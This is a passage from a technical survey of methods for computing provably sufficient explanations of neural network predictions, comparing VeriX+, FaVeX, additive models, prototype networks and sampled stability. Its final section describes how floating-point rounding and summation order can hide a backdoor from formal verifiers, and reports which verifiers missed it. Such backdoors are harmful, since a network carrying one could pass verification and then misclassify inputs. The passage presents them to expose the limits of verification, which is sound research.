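The methods also suit different hardware. FAME computes the costs of all features in one backward pass through the network, and a graphics processor can do most of that work in parallel. Its second phase is less suited to a graphics processor because Marabou runs only on ordinary processors. Merging saves time by leaving fewer neurons for the verifier to process. This probably helps most on an ordinary processor, since a graphics processor handles many neurons of a layer at once and gains less from removing some.

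No published experiment compares the two methods directly. The existing experiments differ in radius, network and baseline, so we can't tell from their times and explanation sizes which method is better. Boumazouza and colleagues present the approaches as complementary. One could use linear bounds to free the easy features in batches, then test the rest individually on merged networks, and run exact checks only on the features that neither method settles.

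## Large networks and the features a verifier cannot decide

On a large network, even a complete verifier may take far too long on some checks, so users set a time limit. If a check reaches the limit, the verifier returns "undecided", and the search must still either keep the feature in the explanation or drop it.

When a verifier cannot decide whether a feature is necessary, the usual rule, which Wu and colleagues follow in VeriX+, is to keep the feature. The final set is still sufficient, but the undecided features in it may be unnecessary.

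A few timeouts do little harm, but on large networks every feature in the explanation may be there because of a timeout. De Palma and colleagues applied the usual rule, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, to CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs. For three MNIST images, the explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took four hours each. The search didn't find a counterexample for any of those pixels, so the result doesn't show whether the prediction depends on most of the image or on a small part of it.

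### How one timeout changes the result

The modified small network from the section on verifiers has the margin

ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(x2 + x3) − ReLU(2x1 + x3 − 2) − 1.75

which is 0.25 at the input (1,1,1). Each free feature can range from 0 to 1, and we test the features in the order x1, x2, x3. With unlimited time, the search frees x1, because the margin stays at 0.25. It then keeps x2 because of the counterexample (1,0,1), and x3 because of (0,1,0). The explanation is {x2, x3}.

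Now suppose the time limit stops the verifier before it can split on a neuron. Linear bounds alone can't show whether x1 can be freed, so the search keeps it fixed. It also keeps x2 fixed, because freeing x2 still allows a counterexample. But with x1 fixed at 1, x3 has no effect on the margin, so the search frees x3 and returns {x1, x2}.

This set is also minimal, although the search hasn't proved it. The input (0,1,0) changes only x1 and x3 and switches the class, so x1 must stay in the set once x3 is free. The search did not find this counterexample because it tested x1 before freeing x3. Attacking the undecided features again at the end would take little time and find such cases. It would probably not have helped on CNN-7, where the search found no counterexample even for the features it tested last.

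### Letting undecided features vary

De Palma and colleagues propose a different rule. Their search sorts the features into three groups:

- features that the verifier has proved irrelevant, in the sense that they can all vary together without changing the class
- features with a counterexample
- undecided features

The explanation includes the features that have a counterexample and the undecided features, although the undecided ones stay free in all later queries. De Palma and colleagues call this a verifier-optimal robust explanation. If the verifier is complete, it decides every feature and the result is an ordinary minimal explanation.

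A small classifier trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has nine features per sample, illustrates the rule. Each free feature can move by up to 0.6, and the search tests the features in order.

| Feature | Undecided features become fixed | Undecided features stay free |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | proved irrelevant | proved irrelevant |
| x6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| x7 | undecided | undecided |
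| x8 | proved irrelevant | counterexample |
| x9 | undecided | counterexample |
| Explanation | {x6, x7, x9} | {x6, x7, x8, x9} |

The two searches diverge at x8. Under the usual rule, x7 is already fixed, and the verifier proves that x8 can vary together with x1 to x5. Under the new rule, x7 varies as well, and the larger box contains a counterexample. The new rule also leads to a counterexample at x9, where the usual search times out.

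Together, the two searches show that x7 can't be dropped from {x6, x7, x9}, which leaves only x9 in doubt. The usual search proved that x1 to x5 and x8 alone can't change the class, so the counterexample for x8 must change x7.

### A larger explanation in ranked parts

De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule can produce a larger explanation. After the first timeout, every later query includes a feature that the verifier couldn't decide in a smaller box. A proof for the larger box would also cover the smaller one, so the verifier will rarely find such a proof. Nearly every feature after the first timeout therefore ends up in the explanation.

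If a later query succeeds, it proves that the undecided features in its box can be freed too, but the published pseudocode frees only the new feature.

In the modified small network, the verifier cannot decide x1, which stays free. With x1 free, x2 and x3 both have counterexamples. The explanation is the whole input, although the same verifier can certify {x1, x2} within the same time limit.

The term "verifier-optimal" is therefore somewhat misleading. The formal definition requires that the verifier can't prove any further feature irrelevant alongside those already proved. The nine-feature example violates this, because the verifier can prove x8 irrelevant alongside x1 through x5. De Palma and colleagues argue that the algorithm meets the definition by construction, but they overlook this case. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may not be the smallest that the verifier can certify.

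De Palma and colleagues reply that the larger explanation is more informative because it ranks its features, treating those with counterexamples as decisive and the undecided ones as less important. For one MNIST digit, the usual explanation covers much of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples cover a small part and suggest how the digit could turn into another.

The ranking is useful, but it doesn't prove which features are necessary. A counterexample for one feature may also change undecided features, even though the explanation holds those fixed. In the modified small network, x3 has a counterexample and x1 is undecided, but {x1, x2} is sufficient without x3.

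The features with counterexamples form a minimal explanation by themselves if the undecided features and the proved ones can all vary together without changing the class. This condition holds in the modified small network, where the features with counterexamples are x2 and x3. If it doesn't hold, those features aren't sufficient. Someone who needs a guarantee therefore has to use the whole explanation, including the undecided features.

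### Results on two larger networks

De Palma and colleagues compared the two rules on CNN-7 and on CNN-3, a narrower network with three layers and about 24,600 ReLUs. These counts are for colour images, so the MNIST versions should have somewhat fewer. Both searches used the OVAL branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The table gives average numbers of pixels.

| Network and data | ε | Usual rule: explanation | Usual rule: time | New rule: explanation | With counterexample | Undecided | New rule: time |
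|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 h | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 4.0 h | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 h |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 h | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

The explanations grew by less than 3%, probably because the search first tests the features that seem easiest to free, so few provable ones remain after the first timeout. The new rule was also three to eight times as fast, because a query can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

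Under the usual rule, the verifier found a proof or a counterexample for 68% of MNIST pixels on CNN-3 and 42% on CNN-7. For CIFAR-10, counting each pixel as one feature, the shares were 55% and 29%. Under the new rule, these shares rose to between 68% and 88%. The increase came entirely from counterexamples, since the number of proofs fell slightly.

Nearly all of those counterexamples probably depend on undecided pixels. The usual search, which let only the proved pixels and one new pixel vary, found no counterexamples. So the new rule does little to help prove that the full explanation is minimal, but it does identify a large group of pixels that would form a minimal explanation if the undecided ones turned out to be irrelevant.

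The evidence also comes from few images, ten for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7, and the radii are large. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-3 to be robust up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and took CNN-7 from earlier work with the same training radii. Many explanations at those radii would probably have been empty. But a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which a viewer would easily notice.

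If all 452 undecided queries per image on CNN-7 had run for the full 60 seconds, an MNIST explanation would have taken seven and a half hours instead of four. On CNN-3, undecided queries took at most 11 seconds on average. Something other than the stated time limit must have ended many of these queries, perhaps a limit on memory or on the number of subproblems. It is therefore hard to say how many more features the verifier could decide with a longer time limit.

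### What makes FaVeX faster

FaVeX, the algorithm by De Palma and colleagues, can follow either rule. It saves time in three ways. The second and third reuse results from earlier queries, which works because consecutive queries are often nearly the same.

**Switching from batches to single features.** FaVeX begins with a binary search like the one in VeriX+, and gives each batch a tenth of the normal time limit. Once it reaches a single feature that it can't free, it tests all the remaining features one at a time. With a good order, the features that can go are mostly at the front of the list, so later batches would nearly always fail. (The pseudocode halves the full list after each failure instead of the failed batch, which must be a misprint.)

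**Reusing branches.** FaVeX saves the final cases from each branch-and-bound search and starts the next query from them. In the breast cancer example, the query for x8 under the usual rule splits on one neuron and then splits one of the halves on another, which leaves three cases. The query for x9 starts with those three cases and skips the two larger problems they came from. This is sound because the cases cover every possible behaviour of the two neurons, whichever features are free. The verifier still has to compute new bounds for each case because the box has grown.

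However, the saved cases must cover everything. When time runs out, the published pseudocode loses the case the verifier was working on, so a later query could miss a counterexample in that case and certify a false claim. According to De Palma and colleagues, the implementation avoids this by never reusing cases from a query that timed out.

When an ordinary attack fails, FaVeX returns to the input where the previous attack came closest to changing the class. It holds the other features at that input's values and varies only the newly added feature, from 128 starting points in parallel.

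The earlier 784-pixel image with a margin of 10 and a radius of 0.02 shows why this works. With 499 pixels free, the worst input has a margin of 10 − 9.98 = 0.02. If the attack has found that input, changing one more pixel by 0.02 brings the margin to zero. An attack started from scratch would have to find the worst values of all 500 pixels. The restricted attack can miss counterexamples that need several features to change together, but this doesn't affect soundness, because FaVeX still frees a feature only after proving that it can.

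On small fully connected networks, De Palma and colleagues added these techniques one after another. All searches follow the usual rule and use the same verifier and order. The times are average seconds per image over 100 test images.

| Search | MNIST, 20 ReLUs, ε = 0.1 | GTSRB, 20 ReLUs, ε = 0.05 | MNIST, 100 ReLUs, ε = 0.2 | GTSRB, 100 ReLUs, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 100 ReLUs, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
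| One at a time | 183 | 518 | 243 | 688 | 468 |
| Binary search | 65 | 345 | 146 | 477 | 198 |
| With branch reuse | – | – | – | 275 | 111 |
| With restricted attacks | 26 | 56 | 58 | 55 | 25 |
| FaVeX (with the switch to single features) | 21 | 26 | 48 | 30 | 14 |

FaVeX is 3 to 16 times as fast as binary search, and the restricted attacks contribute the most to the speedup. Branch reuse doesn't apply in the first three columns, where the verifier calls an exact mixed-integer solver before any splitting.

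The gains are smaller on the larger networks under the new rule. Each cell gives the average time and the number of pixels with a counterexample.

| Network and data | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 1,165 s, 129 | 1,027 s, 134 | 613 s, 160 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,288 s, 209 | 1,367 s, 210 | 1,151 s, 210 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 7,980 s, 142 | 9,165 s, 148 | 4,447 s, 207 |
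| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 s, 464 | 8,284 s, 464 | 6,533 s, 467 |

FaVeX takes nearly half the time off one-at-a-time feature testing on MNIST, but only 5–11% on CIFAR-10. Binary search alone is slower than one-at-a-time testing in three of the four cases, because the explanations are large and most batches fail. Branch reuse doesn't help here either. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons, a split that helped with one query is unlikely to help with the next.

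On CNN-7, stronger attacks found counterexamples for 207 MNIST pixels instead of 142, using the same network and images. A pixel's rank in the explanation therefore depends partly on the strength of the attack.

FaVeX also orders the features by a lower bound on the margin instead of the predicted class's score. For the 100-ReLU network on CIFAR-10, this order gave explanations of 204 pixels, compared with 223 for the VeriX+ order. On MNIST, however, the VeriX+ order gave smaller explanations for three of the four networks. Ranking by the margin makes sense in theory, but it didn't consistently make explanations smaller in these experiments.

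### The scale reached so far

According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers had previously computed minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. The next table gives the main studies' results on images. Radii, hardware and time limits differ, so the times indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Study | Network | Data | ε | Time per image | Minimality proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
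| Ignatiev and colleagues | 15–20 hidden neurons | MNIST | whole range | 53 s | yes |
| Wu, Wu and Barrett (VeriX) | 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.05 | 175 s | if no check timed out |
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX+) | small convolutional | GTSRB | 0.01 | 251 s | if no check timed out |
| Bassan and colleagues | 1,400 sigmoid neurons | MNIST | 0.01 | 122 s | no, incomplete verifier |
| Bassan and colleagues | convolutional, sigmoid | GTSRB | 0.01 | 2.8 h | no, incomplete verifier |
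| Boumazouza and colleagues (FAME) | residual, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 32 min | no, only relative to linear bounds |
| De Palma and colleagues (FaVeX) | 100 ReLUs | GTSRB | 0.1 | 30 s | for nearly all features |
| De Palma and colleagues (FaVeX) | 24,600 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 19 min | no, 252 pixels undecided |
| De Palma and colleagues (FaVeX) | 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 1.8 h | no, 266 pixels undecided |

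"Nearly all" in the 100-ReLU row is inferred from the average sizes. Searches that follow the same order return the same set if a complete verifier answers every query. On GTSRB, the average sizes from the different searches range from 286.99 to 287.02 pixels, so a few queries probably timed out.

So far, explanations have been proven minimal only for tiny networks. A sufficient set of features can be computed for networks thousands of times larger, but it may cover more than half of the image.

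De Palma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that explaining one image still takes roughly an hour for a network with tens of millions of parameters, and that many real-world applications use much larger networks. Their largest network, CNN-7, has 17.2 million parameters. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 10,000 times as many.

The type of network is as much of an obstacle as its size. The FaVeX experiments use only feedforward ReLU networks, and De Palma and colleagues think explaining other architectures at scale will require better verifiers. Even on the small vision transformers in the 2026 verification contest, the winning tool left more than a third of the queries undecided. Explaining a single CIFAR-10 image can take a thousand such queries. Language models present a further problem because words are discrete, and De Palma and colleagues say that handling them may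 require substantial changes to both the verifier and the explanation method.

Even the results for CNN-3 and CNN-7 may not carry over to ordinary networks of the same size, because both were trained with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove. The verifier would probably leave more features undecided for a network trained only for accuracy.

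## Using networks or guarantees that are easier to certify

If checks on a network are still too slow, one can change what the verifier has to prove. One option is to use a network whose structure makes the checks easy, which goes further than the robust training used for CNN-3 and CNN-7. Another is to explain the decision in terms of units in the network's later layers instead of pixels. A third is to accept a guarantee that allows some exceptions.

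### Networks that add up one function per feature

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. With two classes,

margin = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β is a constant and each fᵢ is a network with a single input. Freeing feature i can lower the margin by at most

drop of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − lowest value of fᵢ over the permitted range

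The features can't interact, so a set of features can vary together exactly when their drops add up to less than the margin. FAME's certificate has the same form but uses upper bounds on the drops instead of their exact values. Letting the features with the smallest drops vary first therefore leaves a minimum explanation.

In the earlier four-feature example, with a margin of 1.0 and drops of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the minimum explanation has two features. A one-at-a-time search that freed the last feature first couldn't free any other, so it would return three features, which is minimal but not minimum.

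Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into an algorithm:

1. For each feature, use a verifier on its small network to find an interval that contains the drop.
2. Check whether the drop can exceed the midpoint of the interval, and keep the half that contains it. Do this for all features in parallel.
3. Repeat step 2 until no two intervals overlap, then sort the features from smallest drop to largest.
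4. Use binary search on the full model to find how many features, counted from the start of the list, can vary together. The rest are the explanation.

The algorithm needs the order of the drops but not their exact values. If all four drops in the example start with the interval from 0 to 1, the first round separates 0.3 and 0.4 from the other two. The second separates 0.7 from 0.9, and the third separates 0.3 from 0.4. (The published pseudocode for step 4 fixes the features at the start of the list instead of freeing them, which must be a misprint.)

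Step 4 takes a number of checks proportional to log n. With one processor per feature, the number of sorting rounds grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the initial interval width to the smallest gap between neighbouring drops. The abstract's "logarithmic number of verification queries" leaves out most of the queries, because sorting needs at least one per feature. But each sorting query covers only a tiny network with one input, so it is far easier than a check on the whole model.

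Bassan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the one-at-a-time search on three tabular datasets, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Each cell gives the average explanation size and time.

| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive-model algorithm | 4.0 features, 36 s | 3.8 features, 133 s | 5.6 features, 318 s |
| One at a time, by sensitivity | 16.3 features, 637 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |
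| One at a time, plain order | 16.6 features, 635 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |

On the breast cancer data, the new algorithm is about 18 times as fast and its explanations are a quarter of the size. On the credit data, the sensitivity order already gives explanations very close to the minimum size, so the new algorithm mainly saves time. On FICO HELOC, the new algorithm is slower than both alternatives, although it solves a harder problem. It also can't free any features until it finishes sorting, so a user who stops it early may get nothing useful.

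People usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ at sampled points. To test how reliable sampling is, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but α,β-CROWN could verify only 31% of the explanations on the credit data and 25% on FICO HELOC. Most of the failures probably come from the checks on the full model, where 1,000 points can't cover the combinations of many features.

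The drawback of this approach is that an additive model can't represent interactions between features. For example, it can't predict "yes" exactly when two yes/no features are equal. That may be acceptable for tabular data but less so for images, where the meaning of a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. The minimality argument also needs a single margin. With several classes, a feature can have a different drop for each rival class, which leads back to the knapsack problem from the section on linear bounds.

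### Networks trained to explain themselves

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a short explanation along with its prediction. A second output gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the explanation S contains the features that score at least 0.5.

During training, each input passes through the network twice. After the first pass, the training procedure holds the features in S at their values, changes the others, and runs the network again. It minimises

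prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two passes) + ξ × (sum of the feature scores)

The second term penalises sets that don't preserve the prediction, and the third penalises large sets. To make S sufficient within a radius, the procedure uses a gradient attack to choose the changes.

The network learns these sets, but nobody proves that they are sufficient. The results for a radius of 0.12 show how often the sets survived an attack:

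| Dataset | Share of the input in S | Sets that survived the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

The explanations take almost no time to produce, even for ImageNet photographs. But on ImageNet, an attack found counterexamples to one in five sets. Attacks can also miss counterexamples, so the share of sets that are sufficient may be lower than the share that passed.

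The sets may also be small largely because the networks are robust. Nearly every pixel is outside S, so the procedure closely resembles ordinary adversarial training. If the trained network is robust at this radius, the empty set is also sufficient, and the 11 or so pixels in an average MNIST explanation reveal little about the decision. Attacking the same networks with no pixels fixed would show how much fixing S matters.

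For text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained some networks to keep the same prediction when random tokens (words or parts of words) replace the tokens outside S. The explanations contained 50% of the tokens for film reviews and 54% for pairs of sentences. These sizes look suspicious because, in a separate MNIST experiment, the explanation size settled at 50% when the penalty on large sets was too weak to train the second output.

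A learned set could still save work if a verifier then checked it. A successful check would prove that the set is sufficient without any search, and the one-at-a-time algorithm could then start from that set instead of the whole input. This would only help on networks that a verifier can handle. The method also requires retraining the network, which takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more if the training includes attacks.

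### Explaining a decision with late-layer units

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. If we treat the units that feed into it as the features, a sufficiency check becomes simple arithmetic. Suppose that each unit lies between 0 and 1 and that unit q has the value h_q for the original input. Let Δ_q be its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival. With the units in S fixed,

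lowest margin over the rival = constant + Σ h_qΔ_q (over units in S) + Σ min(0, Δ_q) (over free units)

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, free units one at a time for as long as this number stays positive for every rival.

The formula requires the layer after the chosen units to be linear, so the method doesn't work at every layer. It also requires bounds on the units' values. Sigmoid outputs are bounded, but ReLU outputs have no upper bound. For ReLU, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating bounds from samples, which would make the guarantee statistical.

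In the original small network, the margin is h1 − h2 + h3 − 0.5, and the hidden units can reach at most 3, 3 and 2. At (1,1,1) all three are at these maximums, so freeing h2 can't lower the margin. With h2 free, also freeing h1 could lower the margin to −1.5, and freeing h3 instead could lower it to −0.5. The explanation is therefore {h1, h3}.

But h1 = 2x1 + x2 equals 3 only if x1 and x2 are both 1, and x2 = 1 guarantees class A. Fixing h1 at 3 is therefore enough for every actual input. The calculation keeps h3 because it allows h1 = 3 with h3 = 0, a combination that no input produces. So an explanation that is minimal over unit values may contain units that aren't needed.

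Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on photographs of cats, dogs and birds, using a network with 512 units before the last layer. Their three rules for choosing the next unit produced explanations averaging 354, 372 and 434 units, in 331, 6 and 5 milliseconds. The method is very fast, but even the smallest average is 69% of the units. The guarantee must hold when every free unit ranges from 0 to 1, which is demanding because real images probably use a much smaller part of that space. At test time, Hoarau and colleagues replaced the network's two-layer head with a single linear layer, so the guarantee applies to that modified classifier.

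Few people could make sense of a list of 354 units, and Hoarau and colleagues note that units rarely correspond to recognisable features such as pointed ears. Several units may also capture the same thing. In the small network, h1 mixes x2 with x1, and x1 has no influence on the decision.

Gradient-based methods then turn the selected units into a heatmap of the image to make the result readable. The guarantee doesn't apply to the heatmap, because fixing the highlighted pixels doesn't necessarily fix the values of the selected units.

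### Prototypes as features

Prototype networks have units that are easier to show to a user. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, compares patches of an image's internal representation with prototypes, which are patches from training images. It records the best match for each prototype, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these matches for each class. ProtoPNet explains its prediction by showing the k prototypes with the strongest matches.

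Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that such explanations can mislead. In their example, a network distinguishes two kinds of penguin:

| Prototype | Match | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
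| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If ProtoPNet shows only the strongest match, its explanation is that the royal beak has a match of 8 and nothing else matches better. But another image could fit this description and have matches of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes. Emperor would then win by 137 to 115 if the other matches stayed the same.

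An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the internal representation that guarantees the class for every image that fits them. Here, adding the neck patch is enough for that guarantee. Its match is 3, so no unlisted prototype can match better than 3, and royal leads by at least 80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, but the explanation includes it because it limits how strong the remaining evidence for emperor can be.

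No verifier is needed, because each score is linear in the matches and in the worst case every match is at its upper or lower limit. Soria and colleagues also derive limits from distances, since a patch very close to one prototype must be far from any prototype that is far from the first. These explanations consist of pairs of patches and prototypes.

Across seven image datasets, the average explanation needed more than ten prototypes on all but MNIST, including 25 for photographs of cars and 897 for CIFAR-100. The distance-based explanations sometimes contained thousands of pairs. Soria and colleagues conclude that the size of these explanations weakens the claim that prototype networks are interpretable by design.

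The design of the last layer strongly affects the size of explanations. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks and got some of the smallest explanations from PIP-Net. PIP-Net's match scores never exceed 1, and its weights are never negative and mostly zero, so few prototypes affect any one class. On photographs of pets, an explanation for PIP-Net listed 30 prototypes on average and took 0.08 seconds to compute, compared with 99 prototypes for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net was slightly less accurate, at 88.7% compared with 89.3%. On a dataset with 200 bird species, the distance-based methods timed out for two of the other designs.

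These guarantees cover every image whose matches fit the explanation, with no perturbation radius. But they don't identify which pixel changes leave the matches unchanged, so they can't replace a pixel-level guarantee against tampering.

### Guarantees that allow exceptions

A probabilistic explanation requires the prediction to hold for a stated share of changes instead of all of them. For a distribution D over inputs and an allowance δ, a set S qualifies if

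Pr[z has the same class as x, given that z agrees with x on S] ≥ 1 − δ, with z drawn from D

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* motivates this by arguing that exact explanations are often too large for people to understand. In the original small network, uniformly random inputs fall in class A 75% of the time, so the empty set qualifies as an explanation at (1,1,1) for δ = 0.25. Lowering δ to 0.05 requires fixing x2.

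Allowing exceptions doesn't make the smallest explanation easier to find in the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues were the first to study this problem, in 2021, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites their proof that it is NP^PP-hard for classifiers written as lists of clauses, like the 3-SAT puzzles described earlier. Roughly, NP^PP covers problems solvable by guessing an answer and then checking whether most assignments satisfy some condition. One counterexample is enough to refute exact sufficiency, but when exceptions are allowed, one has to count the counterexamples. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that the problem is also NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks.

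Even minimal explanations become harder to find, because adding a feature to a set can lower the probability that the answer is preserved. Suppose two features have three equally likely values each, and a classifier outputs "yes" when both are 1 or neither is. For the input (1,1), the empty set preserves the answer in 5 of 9 cases, but fixing either feature alone preserves it in only 1 of 3. If we require a probability of at least 50%, the one-at-a-time search starts with both features, cannot drop either, and misses the empty set, which qualifies.

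An efficient algorithm finds exact minimal explanations for decision trees, as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) describes, but finding a minimal probabilistic explanation for them is NP-hard.

### Testing stability by sampling

It is much easier to estimate a probability for one given explanation than to search for the smallest explanation. The estimate only requires running the network, so it is practical even for large models. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) introduced guarantees of this general kind for explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They hide features by setting them to zero, and call an explanation stable if revealing a few more features doesn't change the prediction.

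Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give an example with a photograph of a turtle. The features that LIME selects are enough for a vision transformer to classify it as a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more features changes the prediction to "coral reef".

Their method randomly picks a set of up to r hidden features, reveals it, and checks whether the prediction is the same as for the explanation alone. All such sets are equally likely. The share of unchanged predictions estimates the stability rate, and with

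N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 738 runs of the network, however large the network is and however many features it has.

If none of the samples changes the prediction, fewer are enough:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

If the prediction stays the same in all 59 samples, one can state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the possible additions change it. Jin and colleagues say this certifies "hard stability", which they define as no addition changing the prediction, but the test can't rule out exceptions. With 1,000 hidden features and r = 2, there are about 500,000 possible additions, so 5% is about 25,000. A single feature that changes the prediction whenever it is revealed would appear in only 0.2% of the samples, so 59 samples would probably miss it.

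Stability also differs from a provable explanation in the changes it covers, and neither guarantee implies the other. The stability test only switches hidden features from zero to their original values, whereas a provable explanation covers every permitted value of every free feature.

Smoothing can rule out exceptions, but only for a modified classifier. Xue and colleagues' method averages the network's scores over many randomly masked copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each average score can therefore change by at most λ, and revealing r features can change it by at most rλ. The prediction can't change as long as

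2rλ < gap between the two highest average scores

With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, the explanation is provably stable when any two features are added, but not when three are. A smaller λ extends the guarantee but hides more of each copy, which lowers accuracy. Jin and colleagues object that these guarantees are conservative because they rely on a limit that holds for all inputs. They measure the stability rate by sampling and find that mild smoothing improves it with only a small loss of accuracy.

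### Which option suits which need

| Situation | Option | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data and a free choice of model | Neural additive model | Every permitted change, with a minimum explanation | No interactions between features |
| Many explanations needed at once, and retraining is possible | Self-explaining network | Nothing until a verifier checks the set | Retraining, and sometimes accuracy |
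| Users want to see familiar examples | Prototype network with a sparse last layer | Every image whose matches fit the explanation | The prototypes may be hard to interpret |
| An existing network with bounded units before a linear layer | Late-layer units | Every combination of values of the free units | Large sets of units with unclear meanings |
| A large network that can't be modified | Sampled stability | Most small additions, with a stated confidence | Exceptions remain |
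| A large network that can be smoothed | Smoothing | Every addition of up to r features | Lower accuracy and usually a small r |

If someone might tamper with the input, sampling is a poor choice because an attacker can look for the exceptions that random samples miss. An additive model is the safest option in the table here. If the task needs interactions between features, a large but provably sufficient set from one of the earlier methods is still better than a small one that has only passed tests.

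## Judging a finished explanation

Suppose a company gives an auditor or a safety engineer an image, a set of highlighted pixels and a certificate that those pixels are a sufficient explanation. The recipient didn't run the search that found the pixels and has no particular reason to trust it. Checking an explanation takes much less computation than finding one, but only if the company provides enough information.

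### What to ask for

- The network file, including any preprocessing of the input. A certificate covers one exact set of weights.
- The radius ε, in the units that the network receives. If preprocessing rescales the brightness, a radius of 0.01 can mean a larger or smaller change in the photograph.
- The unit of explanation. In a colour image, "100 features" could mean 100 whole pixels or 100 separate colour values.
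- The verifier, its version and its time limit, with a list of the features it left undecided.
- A proof that the set is sufficient.
- A counterexample for each feature that the company calls necessary.

It is also worth asking for the search order, because a decision can have many minimal explanations and the order selects one of them.

### Checking the certificate

The recipient of an explanation only has to repeat one verifier call to check it, although the search may have made 784. The proof for the final set covers the box in which all the free features vary at once, and this box contains every smaller box from earlier in the search. Running that one query on a second verifier from a different team makes an undetected bug less likely.

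The counterexamples don't require a verifier at all. For the counterexample that comes with feature i, one checks that it

- changes i, and otherwise only features outside the explanation
- changes none of them by more than ε
- makes the network predict a different class.

Checking an MNIST explanation of 180 pixels therefore takes one proof and 180 runs of the network. For the small network at (1,1,1), the whole certificate for {x2} consists of the counterexample (1,0,1) and a proof that the margin stays positive while x1 and x3 range from 0 to 1.

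The first condition is easy to overlook. Many of the counterexamples De Palma and colleagues report for large networks would probably fail it, because they also change undecided features.

### When rounding changes the answer

A verifier usually proves its claim about a mathematical function with exact real numbers. The network in use runs on hardware that stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to the first has no effect. If the hardware adds from left to right, then

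16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

but

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 in both cases, and so does the more precise 64-bit format.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use sums like these to hide backdoors from verifiers. Suppose someone adds a neuron d to the small network that computes the first sum, and changes the score of class B to h2 + 0.5 + 10(1 − d). In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the new term is 0 and {x2} is still a sufficient explanation at (1,1,1). On 32-bit hardware d is 0, which raises B's score by 10. The margin at (1,1,1) becomes −8.5, and the network predicts B for every input. The proof of the explanation therefore holds only in exact arithmetic.

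Szász and colleagues inserted backdoors of this kind into a convolutional MNIST network. Its accuracy was 98.11% when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. Even a setting that looks harmless, such as batch size, can activate a backdoor. With one backdoor, the network failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, but worked normally with the same hardware and software when it received them in batches of ten.

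They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. In this table, a verifier missed a backdoor if it certified any of the images as robust.

| Backdoor | What turns it on | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A different number format from the verifier's | All eight |
| Order 1 | Any of many orders of addition | None |
| Order 2 | Adding the very large number in the first half of the sum | Four |
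| Order 3 | Adding the very large number first or second | All eight |

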